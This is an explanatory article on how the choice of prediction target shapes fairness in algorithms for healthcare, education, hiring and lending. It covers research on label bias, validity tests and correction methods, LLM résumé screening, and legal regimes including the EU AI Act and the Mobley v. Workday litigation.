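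| Target | AUC | Recorded cases, A and B | Places, A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 0.66 | 100 and 100 | 45 and 45 |
| Kidney disease | 0.80 | 100 and 50 | 60 and 30 |

The last column assumes that the model finds recorded cases equally well in both groups. A team that requires an AUC of 0.7 will choose kidney disease as its target, and group B will lose a third of its places. The team won't have intended this loss and can't detect it from the AUC. Doctors' testing habits can make the target both easier to predict and less fair, because people who have had blood tests before are more likely to have them again.

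### Bad measurement or skilled work?

Critics can reasonably call this bad measurement. Social scientists traditionally decide what they want to measure, design a way to measure it, and only then collect data. Some researchers want developers to similarly "pre-register" their target, fixing it before they train a model so that they don't swap it if the AUC is disappointing.

Guerdan and colleagues compare pre-registration to blindfolding the developer. Most teams cannot collect new data, and they learn what their existing data can support only by working with it. Planning did not protect the essay-scoring company, even though its metric had the strongest precedent in its field. The vet's rule for identifying a disease improved because somebody kept looking at individual cases. As a compromise, Guerdan and colleagues propose that teams set a minimum standard for each criterion at the start,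 then experiment freely, and abandon the project if no target meets every standard.

This kind of tinkering is good at fixing faults that people notice. The missing top score was hard to ignore once students were writing 60 drafts, but a disparity between groups can stay hidden if the team looks only at overall accuracy. One interviewee did find a hidden fault, a case of the selective labels problem, in a model meant to flag patients at risk of coeliac disease. The model's target was test results, but doctors had tested only patients who already seemed ill, and the clinic planned to use the model on everyone. The team found no way around this and dropped the project. The discovery owed much to one person's interest in biostatistics. The proposed compromise would catch such faults more reliably if one of the minimum standards covered how well the target measures each group.

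Fifteen interviews and one ethnography can show that these practices exist and the reasoning behind them, but not how common they are. Even a random sample of fifteen data scientists would have a 5% chance of missing a practice that 18% of them follow, and Guerdan and colleagues' sample wasn't random, because they recruited through professional contacts. The interviews also rely on people's memories of their own projects. The ethnographer saw events as they happened, but only at one company and in a project that never went into use. Neither study measured whether changing the target harmed any group.

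### Benchmarks and business figures

People outside the team also influence the target. When an industry compares products by how well they predict one outcome, as American actuaries did with health costs, a product designed to predict something else looks worse. Teams may also follow precedent. One of Guerdan and colleagues' interviewees suggested predicting whether university applicants would reach a grade average of 3.0, because other teams had used that figure for admissions.

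Managers may also prefer a figure they already trust. Another interviewee combined several outcomes into a measure of student engagement, but software engineers and product managers distrusted it when it showed that a new feature had not helped. The interviewee went back to a single outcome that they regarded as "hard data".

A business metric can change who benefits even when the predictions are accurate. Passi and Barocas describe American universities predicting how much a discount would sway each applicant. A university could give one poor student a full scholarship of $20,000 a year, or offer $5,000 a year each to four wealthier students who would otherwise go elsewhere. Those four would each pay the remaining $15,000 a year, bringing in $240,000 over four years. An admissions manager who has to raise revenue would choose the four discounts, but one who has to admit the best students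 regardless of income might not.

### Buying a model with its target

Many organisations buy a finished model, so they never choose its target. *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI* (2024) found that five of the seven cities it studied could not develop their own AI systems. A vendor that sells to many clients has a reason to predict something they all record, so it is likely to care more than any one client does about whether the same target can be used across organisations.

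Colleges that buy early warning systems usually get a prediction of whether a student will finish the course. *Fairness Theatre* (McConvey, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) points out that this is a poor guide to who needs help. It describes a fictional but typical international student who is struggling in his third language. International students have usually completed their courses, so the model predicts that he will too, and no adviser contacts him.

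The college can't change the target, but it can adjust the scores. McConvey and colleagues tried six ways to do this on 168,550 student records from a college in Ontario, using their own model and simulating the limits a vendor's contract would impose. The methods moved errors from one group to another without consistently reducing the disparities. Two of them favoured groups that were already doing well, because they treated small groups as disadvantaged regardless of how their members fared. The study covers one college, but wherever a vendor fixes the target, adjusting the scores cannot add an outcome that the model was never trained to predict.

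Buyers often lack the information to judge what they are getting. Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *Disclosure or Marketing?*, examined 39 forms in which vendors described their AI systems to American public agencies. Although vendors were asked about performance, 21 of the forms contained no results, and 18 of those named a type of measure without a figure. One vendor instead reported that its product cut the time spent writing reports by 70 to 90 percent. A manager who has to save staff time may find that persuasive, but it does not show whom the system favours. The forms were voluntary and mostly public, which gave vendors little reason to reveal weaknesses, and some agencies used them only to start a conversation.

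When many employers buy the same model, its target can also affect the same applicant more than once. Eightfold, a company that ranks job candidates, has customers including Microsoft, Chevron and Bayer, according to Bloomberg Government's *Eightfold AI Sued Over ‘Hidden’ Reports on Job Applicants* (2026). A lawsuit against the company alleges that it scores applicants from 0 to 5 for "likelihood of success", according to National Law Review's *AI Hiring Tools and Consumer Reports* (2026). Suppose three employers each reject half of their applicants. Someone who applies to all three has a 12.5% chance of being rejected by all of them if their judgements are unrelated, but a 50% chance if they use the same score and cut-off. The effect is smaller if the vendor adapts the model to each client.

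### Targets written as instructions

When an employer screens résumés with a general-purpose language model, the target may be a written description of a good candidate rather than a recorded outcome. The model rates each résumé against that description. *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* (2025) gives a sample prompt that asks about experience in the same or a related industry, relevant skills, and education. The prompt also tells the model not to judge people by race, gender or other protected characteristics. But if one group has had less access to an industry, asking for experience in it puts that group at a disadvantage even if the model follows this instruction fully.

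*Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Castleman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models apply such criteria. The researchers generated pairs of résumés in which one candidate had all of the other's relevant qualifications and more. Claude Sonnet 4, released in 2025, chose the better-qualified candidate in 96% of pairs, though many other models did worse. Larger and newer models generally did better, so current ones probably make fewer of these mistakes. But the researchers took the relevant qualifications from the job advertisement, so even if a model made no mistakes, the employer would still not know whether the advertisement describes people who do the job well.

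The advertisement may come from a language model. For *Resume-ing Control*, Surati, Bellini and Black (2026) interviewed 22 American recruiters in late 2025. Some used generative AI to write job descriptions, interview questions and scoring guides, often with little editing. One asked ChatGPT for the percentage match between a résumé and a job description. Another said she could "almost blindly" pass on the 15% of candidates that an AI agent had approved. The recruiters generally felt that they still made the decisions, though the software had often determined what counted as a good candidate. Several were under pressure from their superiors to use AI, including one whose company had made greater use of it a goal for the following year. Surati and colleagues looked for recruiters who already used these tools, so the interviews cannot show how common the practice is.

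A single phrase can make a written target fail. ProPublica reported on a prompt for finding contracts that the US Department of Veterans Affairs could cancel. Despite the prompt's instructions, the model marked many audit and compliance contracts for cancellation because it classified them as "soft services".

In April 2025 officials affiliated with the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting body set up under President Trump, cancelled more than 1,400 grants from the National Endowment for the Humanities. They had given ChatGPT short descriptions of 1,162 grants, according to court exhibits published by ACLS, an association of scholarly societies that sued over the cancellations. The prompt began, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" (diversity, equity and inclusion). It required a "Yes" or "No" answer with a brief explanation, Fortune (2026) reports. Because the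 question included the words "at all", even a slight connection was enough for a "Yes". According to PBS, the projects that officials labelled as DEI in this way included an anthology of short fiction by Jewish writers from the Soviet Union.

The government argued that ChatGPT was responsible for any such classification. The judge rejected this argument, and SDNY Blog quotes her finding that DOGE had selected the tool, written the prompt and defined the criterion.

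## Testing a target and replacing it

An organisation that doubts its target usually starts with the figures it already has, such as the model's overall accuracy and its calibration for each group. These can look good even when the target fits the goal poorly, as in the care programme, and acting on them can do harm.

### A fairness repair that widens the gap

In *A Causal Perspective On Label Bias*, Mhasawade, D'Amour and Pfohl (2024) demonstrated the harm on the synthetic version of the care-programme data. They trained a model to predict cost without using race. Among patients with equal scores, White patients cost more and Black patients had more chronic conditions. A team that trusted its target would notice only the difference in cost, conclude that the model was scoring Black patients too high, and add race as an input. When the researchers added race, costs became equal at the 55th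 percentile, where referral to a doctor begins, but the gap in chronic conditions widened.

Adding race to the model works the same way as adding past spending. It improves the cost predictions and lowers the ranking of patients who cost less than others who are equally ill.

Mhasawade and colleagues' definition of a biased target follows from this. Let Ŷ be the best possible prediction of the target, made with knowledge of each person's group, and let G be the goal. The target is biased if, at some score s,

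E[G | Ŷ = s, A] ≠ E[G | Ŷ = s, B]

Nobody can check this condition directly when G is missing from the records. An auditor needs a second measure to stand in for it.

### A working procedure

The procedure has five steps. Suppose a school district has 20,000 pupils and 2,000 places for extra reading lessons, and its model predicts which pupils a teacher will refer.

1. Write down the goal without mentioning the data. Here it is to help the pupils who read worst.
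2. Find a second measure of the goal that played no part in training. The district gives a short reading test to 4,000 pupils chosen at random.
3. Compare the groups at equal scores on that measure. Among pupils with the same score, those in group A average 48 marks on the test and those in group B average 41, so pupils in group B have to read worse to get the same score.
4. Retrain the model on other targets, keeping everything else the same. The district uses half of the tested pupils to train a model that predicts test marks.
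5. Compare who gets a place under each target, and what the organisation gives up. The district uses the other half of the tested pupils for this.

| Target | Group B's share of places | Selected pupils who read below the standard | Selected pupils whom a teacher referred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher's referral | 35% | 55% | 60% |
| Reading test | 50% | 70% | 48% |

With the new target, the district finds more weak readers, but fewer of the pupils selected have a teacher's referral. That loss matters if teachers notice problems that a short test misses. The district also has to pay for 4,000 tests, and running fewer would leave the result too uncertain. Even with 4,000, only about 200 of the pupils held back for the comparison would be in the top tenth, so the 70% has a margin of about six points either way.

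The Oracle Test, a thought experiment, helps with the first step. The team imagines a model that predicts the target perfectly and asks what would still worry them about using it. Any worry that remains is about the target, because a perfect model makes no errors. Researchers devised the test for child-welfare screening, and the simulated oracles for tax audits are a quantitative version of it.

### Measurement before prediction

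The Oracle Test works because building a model involves two separate tasks. Two years before the interviews with data scientists, Guerdan, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Ground(less) Truth*, called them measurement and prediction. In the measurement step, the developer decides how to estimate the goal from what the organisation has recorded:

Ĝ = F(X, D, Y)

where X is a person's characteristics, D is the past decision about them, and Y is one or more recorded outcomes. In the prediction step, a model learns to predict Ĝ from the characteristics known when the decision is made. Developers who train directly on Y have assumed that Ĝ = Y, often without writing it down. Records held back from training test only the prediction step.

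Guerdan and colleagues list five ways in which the assumption can fail. The care programme could suffer from all of them:

- Measurement error: cost understates how ill some patients are.
- Intervention effects: a nurse kept a patient out of hospital last year, so her costs were low, and the model learns that patients like her don't need a nurse.
- Selective labels: the records show how a patient fared with the programme or without it, never both.
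- Selection bias: past enrolment depended on patients' characteristics, so the records contain few enrolled patients from some groups.
- Confounding: something missing from the data, such as what a patient told the doctor, affected both enrolment and later health.

Of the five problems, only measurement error applies when the decision cannot change the outcome, such as when a model classifies an online comment as abusive or not. In the care programme, replacing cost with a better measure of illness would not solve the other four.

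Guerdan and colleagues recommend, among other checks, training a model on one outcome and testing it on several others that should also reflect the goal, as the 2019 experiment with three health targets did. Good results on all of them support the target, but only weakly if the outcomes share a fault. For example, total cost, emergency visits and hospital admissions all depend on how easily a patient can get care, so a model could do well on all three and still miss people who seldom see a doctor.

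### What counts as a second measure

Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *RISED*, a set of tests for medical models that are about to go into use, give three conditions for an acceptable measure of need:

- It is not calculated from the target, or from the inputs used to construct the target.
- A clinician would defend it as a measure of need, as opposed to use of care.
- It comes from outside the data that feed the model.

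Suitable measures for testing a target include severity scores that nurses record at the time, triage levels, and deaths after discharge taken from separate records. The target itself, the model's inputs, and later measures of how much care patients used are unsuitable.

Whether a model passes can depend on how need is measured. *RISED* sets a minimum rank correlation of 0.70 between a model's scores and need. For one model, tested on synthetic patients, the correlation was 0.732 when need was measured by the target itself and 0.599 when it was measured by an index of the patients' other illnesses. For another, tested on real records of 99,492 hospital stays by people with diabetes, it was 0.149 with the target and 0.762 with the number of earlier hospital stays, which was one of the model's inputs. Each model passes on one measure and fails on the other, so a vendor free to choose the measure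 could make either one pass.

Bellibatlu and colleagues therefore don't let this check block a model. If the result is poor, the team is told to obtain an independent measure. Blocking a model because of a bad measure of need would be arbitrary, but the rule leaves a large gap, because a model with the wrong target could pass every check that can block it. Those checks cover how stable the model's decisions are, how well it predicts the target in each group, and how quickly and consistently it works.

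A measure can also meet all three conditions and still be biased, for example if triage nurses underrate one group's pain. Mhasawade and colleagues' method requires at least one unbiased second measure, and they leave open how to recognise a biased target without one. In their simulations, a noisier measure showed a smaller gap between groups, although the true gap was the same. Finding a gap on a sound second measure is therefore stronger evidence than finding no gap. Several measures with different faults help, as the blood tests and blood pressure readings did in the hospital study.

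### Does the model predict something it should not?

Sometimes there is no good measure of the goal, but everyone agrees on what the model must not predict. The statistician Amanda Coston bases a test on this in *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms*. The term "discriminant validity" comes from psychology, where a questionnaire about depression should measure depression and not anxiety.

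The auditor names one or more permitted outcomes, each a reasonable stand-in for the goal, and one forbidden outcome, such as race. The model has discriminant validity with respect to the forbidden outcome if its average error there is larger than its average error on every permitted one:

E[error on forbidden outcome] > E[error on permitted outcome j], for every j

The score was built to predict only one of these outcomes, so the auditor first uses a curve fitted on separate data to convert it into a probability for each outcome. The auditor then ranks each person's errors from smallest to largest and averages the forbidden outcome's rank across people. With three permitted outcomes and one forbidden one, the average would be 2.5 if the model predicted all four equally well. Shuffling the errors within each person thousands of times shows how high the average could get by chance. The model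 passes if the real average is higher than chance would plausibly produce.

Coston tried this on American law students' records. The model used admission test scores and undergraduate grades to predict whether a student's first-year grades would be above the median. The permitted outcomes were first-year grades, final grades and passing the bar exam. Gender was the worst-predicted outcome for 45.7% of students and the best-predicted for 2.4%, so the model passed for gender. It did not pass for race, recorded only as White or non-White, which was the best-predicted outcome for 91%.

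Training a second model to hide race from its predictions did not change the result. Its scores were less correlated with race (0.10) than with any permitted outcome (0.14 to 0.21), so an auditor who looked only at correlations might have approved it.

The result for race is weaker than it looks, because 93% of the students in the data were White. If a score contained no information about race, the conversion step would give every student a 93% chance of being White, which is nearly right for most of them. Its average log loss, the error measure used here, would be about 0.25, compared with 0.69 for an evenly split outcome such as above-median grades. A completely random score would therefore fail the test for race. Measuring how much the score improves on a guess based only on how common each outcome is would remove this problem.

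The AUC is better evidence about the original model because it does not depend on how common an outcome is. It was 0.89 for race, 0.76 for passing the bar exam and 0.63 for first-year grades, the outcome the model was trained on. Grades also depend on which law school a student attends, which complicates the comparison. For the model trained to hide race, the failed test may reflect little more than the 93%.

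A failed test is inconclusive because the procedure is designed to limit only the chance of passing a bad model, which it keeps to 5%. With few records, even a good model will often fail. Coston recommends collecting more data first and, if the model still fails, reconsidering the target instead of adjusting the model until it passes.

Passing proves little about the target either. Coston also tested COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, with re-arrest as the permitted outcome. The test could not establish that the score predicted re-arrest better than it predicted being under 25. It also narrowly failed to establish this for race, with a p-value of 0.0255 where 0.025 was needed. A slightly larger sample might have produced a pass, but re-arrest would still have been a poor measure of offending. A cost model could similarly pass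 by predicting cost better than it predicts race. To test cost itself as a target, the auditor would have to make high cost the forbidden outcome and serious illness the permitted one, which again requires a measure of illness.

### Correcting a target with outside knowledge

If other research has measured how often a target misses people, a developer can build that rate into the model. *Hierarchical Bayesian Models to Mitigate Systematic Disparities in Prediction with Proxy Outcomes* does this for diabetes in the United States, where an estimated 29% of uninsured people with diabetes are undiagnosed, compared with 16% of those with insurance.

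Suppose 10% of insured people and 10% of uninsured people have diabetes. Doctors find 84% of cases among the insured and 71% among the uninsured, so they will have diagnosed 8.4% of the insured and 7.1% of the uninsured. A model trained on diagnoses therefore rates the uninsured as healthier. Dividing each group's diagnosis rate by the share of cases that doctors find gives 10% for both.

The full model assumes everyone has an unobserved level of severity. People have diabetes if their severity is above zero, but doctors diagnose them only if it is above a higher threshold, and that threshold is higher for the uninsured. The researchers set both thresholds from the outside estimates because they could not work them out from diagnosis records alone. They could check the result because the national health survey they used also included blood tests.

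| Model | Share of people classified correctly | Share of positive predictions that were right |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on diagnoses, without insurance status | 85.8% | 57.4% |
| Trained on diagnoses, with insurance status | 85.8% | 57.3% |
| Corrected for missed diagnoses | 86.2% | 58.5% |
| Trained on true disease status | 86.1% | 58.9% |

The correction did about as well as having the true outcome. It made predicted risk closely match actual risk among both insured and uninsured people, whereas the uncorrected models had understated risk for both groups. But it barely changed the accuracy figures, so a team that looked only at those might have thought it pointless.

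The method depends on the outside estimates. If 40% of uninsured people with diabetes were undiagnosed instead of 29%, a diagnosis rate of 7.1% would mean that 11.8% had the disease. A developer can rerun the model across the plausible range and see whether the decisions change. For crime, nobody knows the true rate, so rerunning the model can show how much the decisions depend on the assumption but not which assumption is right. The developer also needs to know each person's group to apply the correction. Using insurance status may be acceptable, but using race in this way may break laws against treating people differently because of it.

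### Asking the patient

A more direct fix is to train on something closer to the goal. Doctors judge knee arthritis partly by a grade that a radiologist gives the x-ray. Black patients report more knee pain than other patients, and the grade explains little of the difference. Pierson, Cutler and colleagues trained a model to predict, from a knee x-ray, how much pain the patient reported (*An algorithmic approach to reducing unexplained pain disparities in underserved populations*, 2021).

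The radiologists' grades accounted for 9% of the racial gap in pain, while the model's predictions accounted for 43%. If the gap were 10 points, 9.1 points would remain between patients with equal grades, and 5.7 between patients with equal predictions. The predictions plausibly explained anywhere from about 3 to 12 times as much of the gap as the grades did, and even the low end of that range is a substantial improvement.

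The x-rays evidently contained information about pain that the standard grades left out, and a model trained to copy the grades would have left it out too. Reported pain is still a proxy if the goal is to choose patients for surgery, because an operation on the joint won't relieve pain that comes from somewhere else. Training a model to predict reported pain also requires a pain questionnaire for each x-ray, which an archive of x-rays and grades does not contain.

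### Limiting what a model can learn from biased ratings

Sometimes an organisation has only biased ratings. Islev, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings*, kept the ratings and changed the inputs. They used 1,112 applications to a master's programme in public policy, which admissions staff had scored from 4 to 20. The researchers treated these scores as correct and added bias by raising men's scores by an average of b points and lowering women's by the same amount.

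Documents are often converted into embeddings, long lists of numbers that summarise a text, before being fed into a model. Here each application became about 1,000 numbers. A model could predict an applicant's gender from these almost perfectly, with an AUC of 99.6%. Replacing names, pronouns and other explicit signs of gender with neutral words reduced the AUC only to 81.2%.

To measure the effect on predictions, the researchers made a male and a female version of each application and compared their predicted scores. Their theory gives the average difference as

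male version − female version = −0.67 + 2b × 0.912

The −0.67 is the difference when the ratings have no added bias, and 0.912 measures how strongly the altered details change the model's estimate that the applicant is a man. The same application scores higher as a man's than as a woman's by 1.15 points when b = 1 and by 3.89 points when b = 2.5, on a scale where most applicants score between 10 and 17. At b = 2.5, almost no women were left in the top fifth.

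The proposed repair replaces the embeddings with a rubric of 396 items that admissions staff consider relevant. Of these, 335 describe academic record, 39 letters of recommendation, 14 essays and 8 work history. Language models scored every application on every item. A model trained on the rubric scores and the biased ratings treated the male and female versions virtually the same. At every level of bias, its top fifth contained more women and had higher original scores than the top fifth from any alternative the researchers compared.

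The rubric model predicted the biased ratings less accurately than the models that used embeddings, but it predicted the original scores more accurately. The theorem about adding inputs describes this situation. A developer who had only the biased ratings would have picked the wrong model.

The experiment favoured the rubric in two ways. First, the researchers measured quality by the staff's own scores, and they built the rubric with staff from the same programme to capture what those staff look for. Second, the added bias depended only on gender, which the rubric was designed to leave out. Real bias can work through relevant criteria. Islev and colleagues give the example of women doing more public service. In that case, scores from raters biased against women would train the model to give public service too little weight, and the rubric would not prevent it.

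Building a rubric also takes a lot of work. The researchers studied evaluation guidelines, watched staff assess applications, sat in on committee discussions, and resolved disagreements between human and machine scores by hand. An employer with hundreds of different jobs might need hundreds of rubrics.

With no added bias, the embedding model still favoured the female version of an application (−0.67). The researchers think the embeddings missed relevant qualities that were more common among women, so the model used gender as a proxy for them. A model that also had the rubric showed almost no such difference. The researchers suggest that missing inputs, and not only biased hiring records, could explain why Amazon's recruiting tool penalised the word "women's". An auditor who finds that a model treats groups differently should therefore check the inputs before concluding that the target is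 the cause.

### When the fairness figure becomes the target

Some organisations keep their target and require a fairness metric to be equal across groups. That metric is itself a proxy for treating people well, and equalising it does not always achieve that goal. *Designing Equitable Algorithms* (Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with diabetes screening. Earlier research suggests that screening is worthwhile for people whose risk is above 1.5%. The researchers used survey data on 18,000 people to estimate risk from age, body mass index, and race or ethnicity.

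| | White patients | Asian patients |
|---|---|---|
| Share with a risk above 1.5% | 76% | 93% |
| Share of people with diabetes missed by a 1.5% cut-off | 1.7% | Less than 0.1% |
| Cut-off that makes screening rates equal | About 1% | About 2.5% |
| Cut-off that makes the share missed equal | 0.9% | 2.5% |

Either way of equalising the figures improves the fairness measure but leaves some patients in both groups worse off. It means screening White patients for whom screening does more harm than good, and not screening Asian patients with a 2% risk, who would benefit.

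This argument relies on the risk estimates being right. In the earlier example, two groups have the same need, but the target is too low by a fixed amount for one of them. Equal selection rates would then choose the right people, because the ranking within each group is still correct. An organisation can't tell which situation it is in without knowing how need differs between the groups, and it can't learn that from a biased target.

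The effect of adding a person's group to a model also depends on the target. When Chohlas-Wood and colleagues left out race and ethnicity, the model wrongly advised against screening for nearly 14% of Asian patients and wrongly recommended it for about 9% of White patients. Including race and ethnicity corrected these errors because the survey measured the disease itself. In the care-programme data, where the target was cost, including race widened the gap in illness.

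The fairness figure can also be wrong because the auditor doesn't know who belongs to which group. American lenders generally cannot ask about race outside mortgage lending, so auditors often infer it from surnames and addresses. Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026), in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, show that each inferred group includes people of other races. Suppose Black drivers pay an average of $1,200 for car insurance and White drivers $1,000. If 30% of the people the auditor labels Black are White, and 5% of those labelled White are Black, the auditor will measure averages of $1,140 and $1,010, a gap of $130 instead of $200.

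Inferring race can also make the gap look larger than it is. If the White drivers labelled Black live in expensive areas and pay $1,300, the average for people labelled Black rises to $1,230 and the measured gap to $220. Xin and colleagues compared inferred race with the self-reported race of voters in North Carolina, using average insurance premiums by postcode, and found that inference could make estimated gaps smaller or larger. Researchers can limit the problem by calculating a range for the gap, as the tax-audit study did.

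Even an accurately measured fairness figure can improve without anyone in the disadvantaged group gaining. In 2022 Meta, the owner of Facebook, settled a US Department of Justice case over housing ads. It agreed to build a system that brings the mix of people who see an ad closer to the mix of people eligible to see it. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, tested the system from outside by buying ads. The system reduced the differences between groups but raised the cost of reaching each person, so the same budget reached fewer people.

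Suppose an ad for flats used to reach 6,000 men and 4,000 women from equally large eligible groups. If the system makes each person more expensive to reach, the same money might now reach 3,900 of each. The gap would be gone, but 100 fewer women would see the ad. The settlement's figure is also based on how often an ad appears, so showing it twice to one woman counts the same as showing it once to two women. Imana and colleagues tested an alternative that reached more people in every group at a lower cost, which suggests that the loss came from Meta's design and was not an unavoidable result of evening out the audience.

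## Who answers for the choice: law, audit and internal control

The settlement with Meta set a numerical target and let the company decide how to meet it. Many rules on predictive models similarly restrict a model's inputs or compare its outputs across groups, but leave the organisation free to choose what the model predicts. The care-programme algorithm did not use race and predicted cost about equally well for Black and White patients, so it would have passed checks on race as an input and on accuracy.

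| Rule | What it examines | Does it cover the target? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, documentation and data duties | Data, design choices and results | Yes, from December 2027 for hiring, credit and benefits |
| US law on practices with unequal effects | Results, then the reasons for them | Yes, once someone has shown an unequal effect |
| New York City's hiring audits | Selection rates | No |
| US health regulation on decision tools (2024) | Inputs such as race and age, with a general ban on discrimination | Only through the general ban |

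### The European duty to write the target down

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 places its heaviest duties on the providers of "high-risk" systems, which include many systems for hiring, credit scoring and public benefits. A provider, the company that develops a system or sells it under its own name, must keep technical documentation. The European Commission's *Annex IV* page lists the minimum contents, including "what the system is designed to optimise for", the reasoning and assumptions behind the main design choices, and an explanation of why the performance metrics are appropriate. Under the rules on the European Commission's *Article 10* page, providers must also formulate assumptions about what the data are supposed to measure and examine the data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination.

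These duties cover the target. The maker of a care-programme algorithm would have to state that its model predicts cost and that the maker assumes cost measures need, and an official who read this would know what to question. But the Act does not require a provider to list the targets it rejected or to work out whom each would have selected. A provider could also defend its metric by saying that the whole industry uses it, which was true of cost.

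Few outsiders will see the documentation. Among the uses the Act lists as high-risk, independent assessors currently examine only biometric systems, so a provider of hiring software checks its own compliance. National bodies that protect fundamental rights can obtain the documents through the market surveillance authority if they need them for their work, but rejected applicants have no right to them.

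None of this applies to hiring or credit models yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July, postponed the start date for these uses from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. For AI in products that already have their own safety rules, the date is 2 August 2028.

Systems already on the market on the start date are exempt until their design changes significantly, although those meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. This exemption could discourage vendors from correcting a flawed target. A vendor that switched from predicting cost to predicting illness would probably have made a significant change and become subject to the full duties, while a competitor that kept predicting cost would remain exempt.

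The same regulation should reduce auditors' need to infer people's ethnicity from names and addresses. Providers and users of AI systems may now process sensitive data such as ethnicity to detect and correct bias if no other data would do, but they must protect the data and delete it afterwards.

The Act still leaves open how a provider should look for bias. In *Underrepresentation, label bias, and proxies*, Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) tested which faults in the data matter most by damaging the training records of seven datasets. In some versions they removed members of a disadvantaged group, and in others they changed some of its members' favourable labels to unfavourable ones. They left the test records unchanged. Removing people did less harm than researchers commonly assume, while wrong labels did far more, especially when other inputs revealed who belonged to the group.

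A provider that concentrates on making its data representative, which the Act also requires, may therefore overlook the larger problem. The researchers had an advantage over providers because they knew which labels they had changed. They also treated the original labels as correct, but one of the datasets records reoffending by American defendants, and those labels may have been biased from the start.

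### A different target as the less discriminatory alternative

American law prohibits some practices that apply equally to everyone but affect groups unequally, even if nobody intended the effect. Lawyers call this disparate impact. Congress wrote the doctrine into Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, the main law against discrimination at work, in 1991. A hiring case has up to three stages:

1. The applicant shows that a particular practice selects people of one race or sex, for example, at a much lower rate than others.
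2. The employer has to show that the practice is related to the job and consistent with business necessity.
3. If the employer succeeds, the applicant can still win by identifying an alternative that serves the employer's needs with a less unequal effect, and that the employer refuses to adopt.

Suppose 500 men and 500 women apply to a warehouse that has 150 jobs. Its model predicts how much overtime each applicant will work, and selects 100 men and 50 women. The employer defends this by saying it needs overtime in busy months. The women's lawyers then train a model on the same records to predict how many orders each person will pack in a year. This model selects 80 men and 70 women, and in past data the people it selects pack as many orders as those the employer's model selects. The employer may lose the case if it refuses to switch models without a good reason.

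The target matters at the second and third stages. An employer that proves its model predicts overtime accurately has not proved that the job requires that much overtime. The 2019 experiment with three health targets is a good template for evidence at the third stage, because it compared who would be selected and what the organisation would give up under each target. But applicants need the employer's records to run such a comparison, and they usually get them only after a court has allowed the case to proceed.

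The third stage does not apply to age claims. In *Smith v. City of Jackson* (2005), the Supreme Court held that an employer need only have relied on a reasonable factor other than age, and need not show that no less harmful method was available. An older applicant could still argue that a target was unreasonable, but showing that a less harmful one existed would not be enough.

Lenders have faced a similar test under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. A lender that predicts missed payments within two years, instead of total losses, might have to justify that choice if it turns away more applicants from one group. The test for credit rests mainly on a regulation rather than explicit words in the statute, so an agency can withdraw it more easily. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau moved to withdraw it in November 2025.

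### The federal retreat

On 23 April 2025 President Trump signed an order directing the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) and the Justice Department to stop using disparate impact to enforce civil rights law, as Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* reports. The EEOC has also deleted its guidance on assessing the unequal effects of hiring algorithms.

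An executive order cannot repeal a statute, so Title VII still contains the three stages and applicants can still sue, but they have lost an ally with the power to investigate. An individual applicant sees one rejection and cannot work out selection rates from it. Many applicants do not know that an employer used AI, and experts give this as one reason for the small number of lawsuits, according to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026).

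States can go further than federal law. Mills (2026), in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*, reports that since October 2026 a Connecticut law has barred employers from using AI as a defence against discrimination claims. This makes the employer responsible for a model's results, but the applicant still has to show that the results were discriminatory.

### Mobley v. Workday

The most important private case is against Workday, which supplies recruitment software to more than 11,500 organisations. Derek Mobley sued in 2023 after companies using the software rejected him for more than 100 jobs. He and the other plaintiffs allege that it discriminates by race, sex, age and disability. Workday denies this, and no court has yet decided whether it is true.

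Workday argued that it could not be liable because it was not the employer. *Emerging Liability for AI-Driven Hiring Tools*, from the law firm Maynard Nexsen, explains that Judge Rita Lin let the claims proceed on the theory that Workday acts as its customers' agent. If that theory holds, a vendor that chooses a model's target can be liable for that choice, along with the employers that buy the product.

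In May 2025 Lin provisionally allowed applicants over 40 to pursue their age claims together. According to the law firm Akin Gump's *District Court Grants Preliminary Certification of Collective Action*, the applicants had alleged a single policy of using Workday's system to score, sort, rank or screen people. HR Dive (2026) reports that in March 2026 Lin rejected Workday's argument that the federal age discrimination law protects only existing employees from practices with unequal effects. In June Lin also let claims under California law go ahead, along with a claim that the software screens out people with disabilities through "proxy indicators" such as employment gaps.

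Workday replied that its technology "looks only at job qualifications, not protected traits". Workday is defending the inputs, but a model that leaves out age can still favour younger applicants, for instance if it predicts something that older applicants are less likely to have because of their careers.

Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) describes the three features that the plaintiffs challenge. One compares a résumé with the job posting, another measures how well an application matches the employer's requirements, and the third finds past applicants for recruiters to reconsider. The first two apparently measure how well a person fits a written description. If the plaintiffs prove an unequal effect, the court may have to examine the choice of target by considering whether those descriptions reflect what the jobs require.

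It may never get that far, because on 10 November 2026 Workday asked the court to break up the group of age-discrimination claimants, which more than 15,000 people have joined, and to reject wider classes that could include millions of applicants. Workday argues that two different companies built the features using different data, and that each customer decides whether to switch them on and how to configure them. According to Mills, the hearing on the age group is on 9 March 2027. *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (Dayton's BIN 1340, 2026) reports a hearing on the wider classes in the same month.

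The argument about customers has some force, because an employer that writes a bad job description has helped choose the target. But if the court accepts it, each applicant might have to sue separately, and few could afford the statistical evidence. A case about one employer's settings would also provide little evidence about a feature that thousands of employers share.

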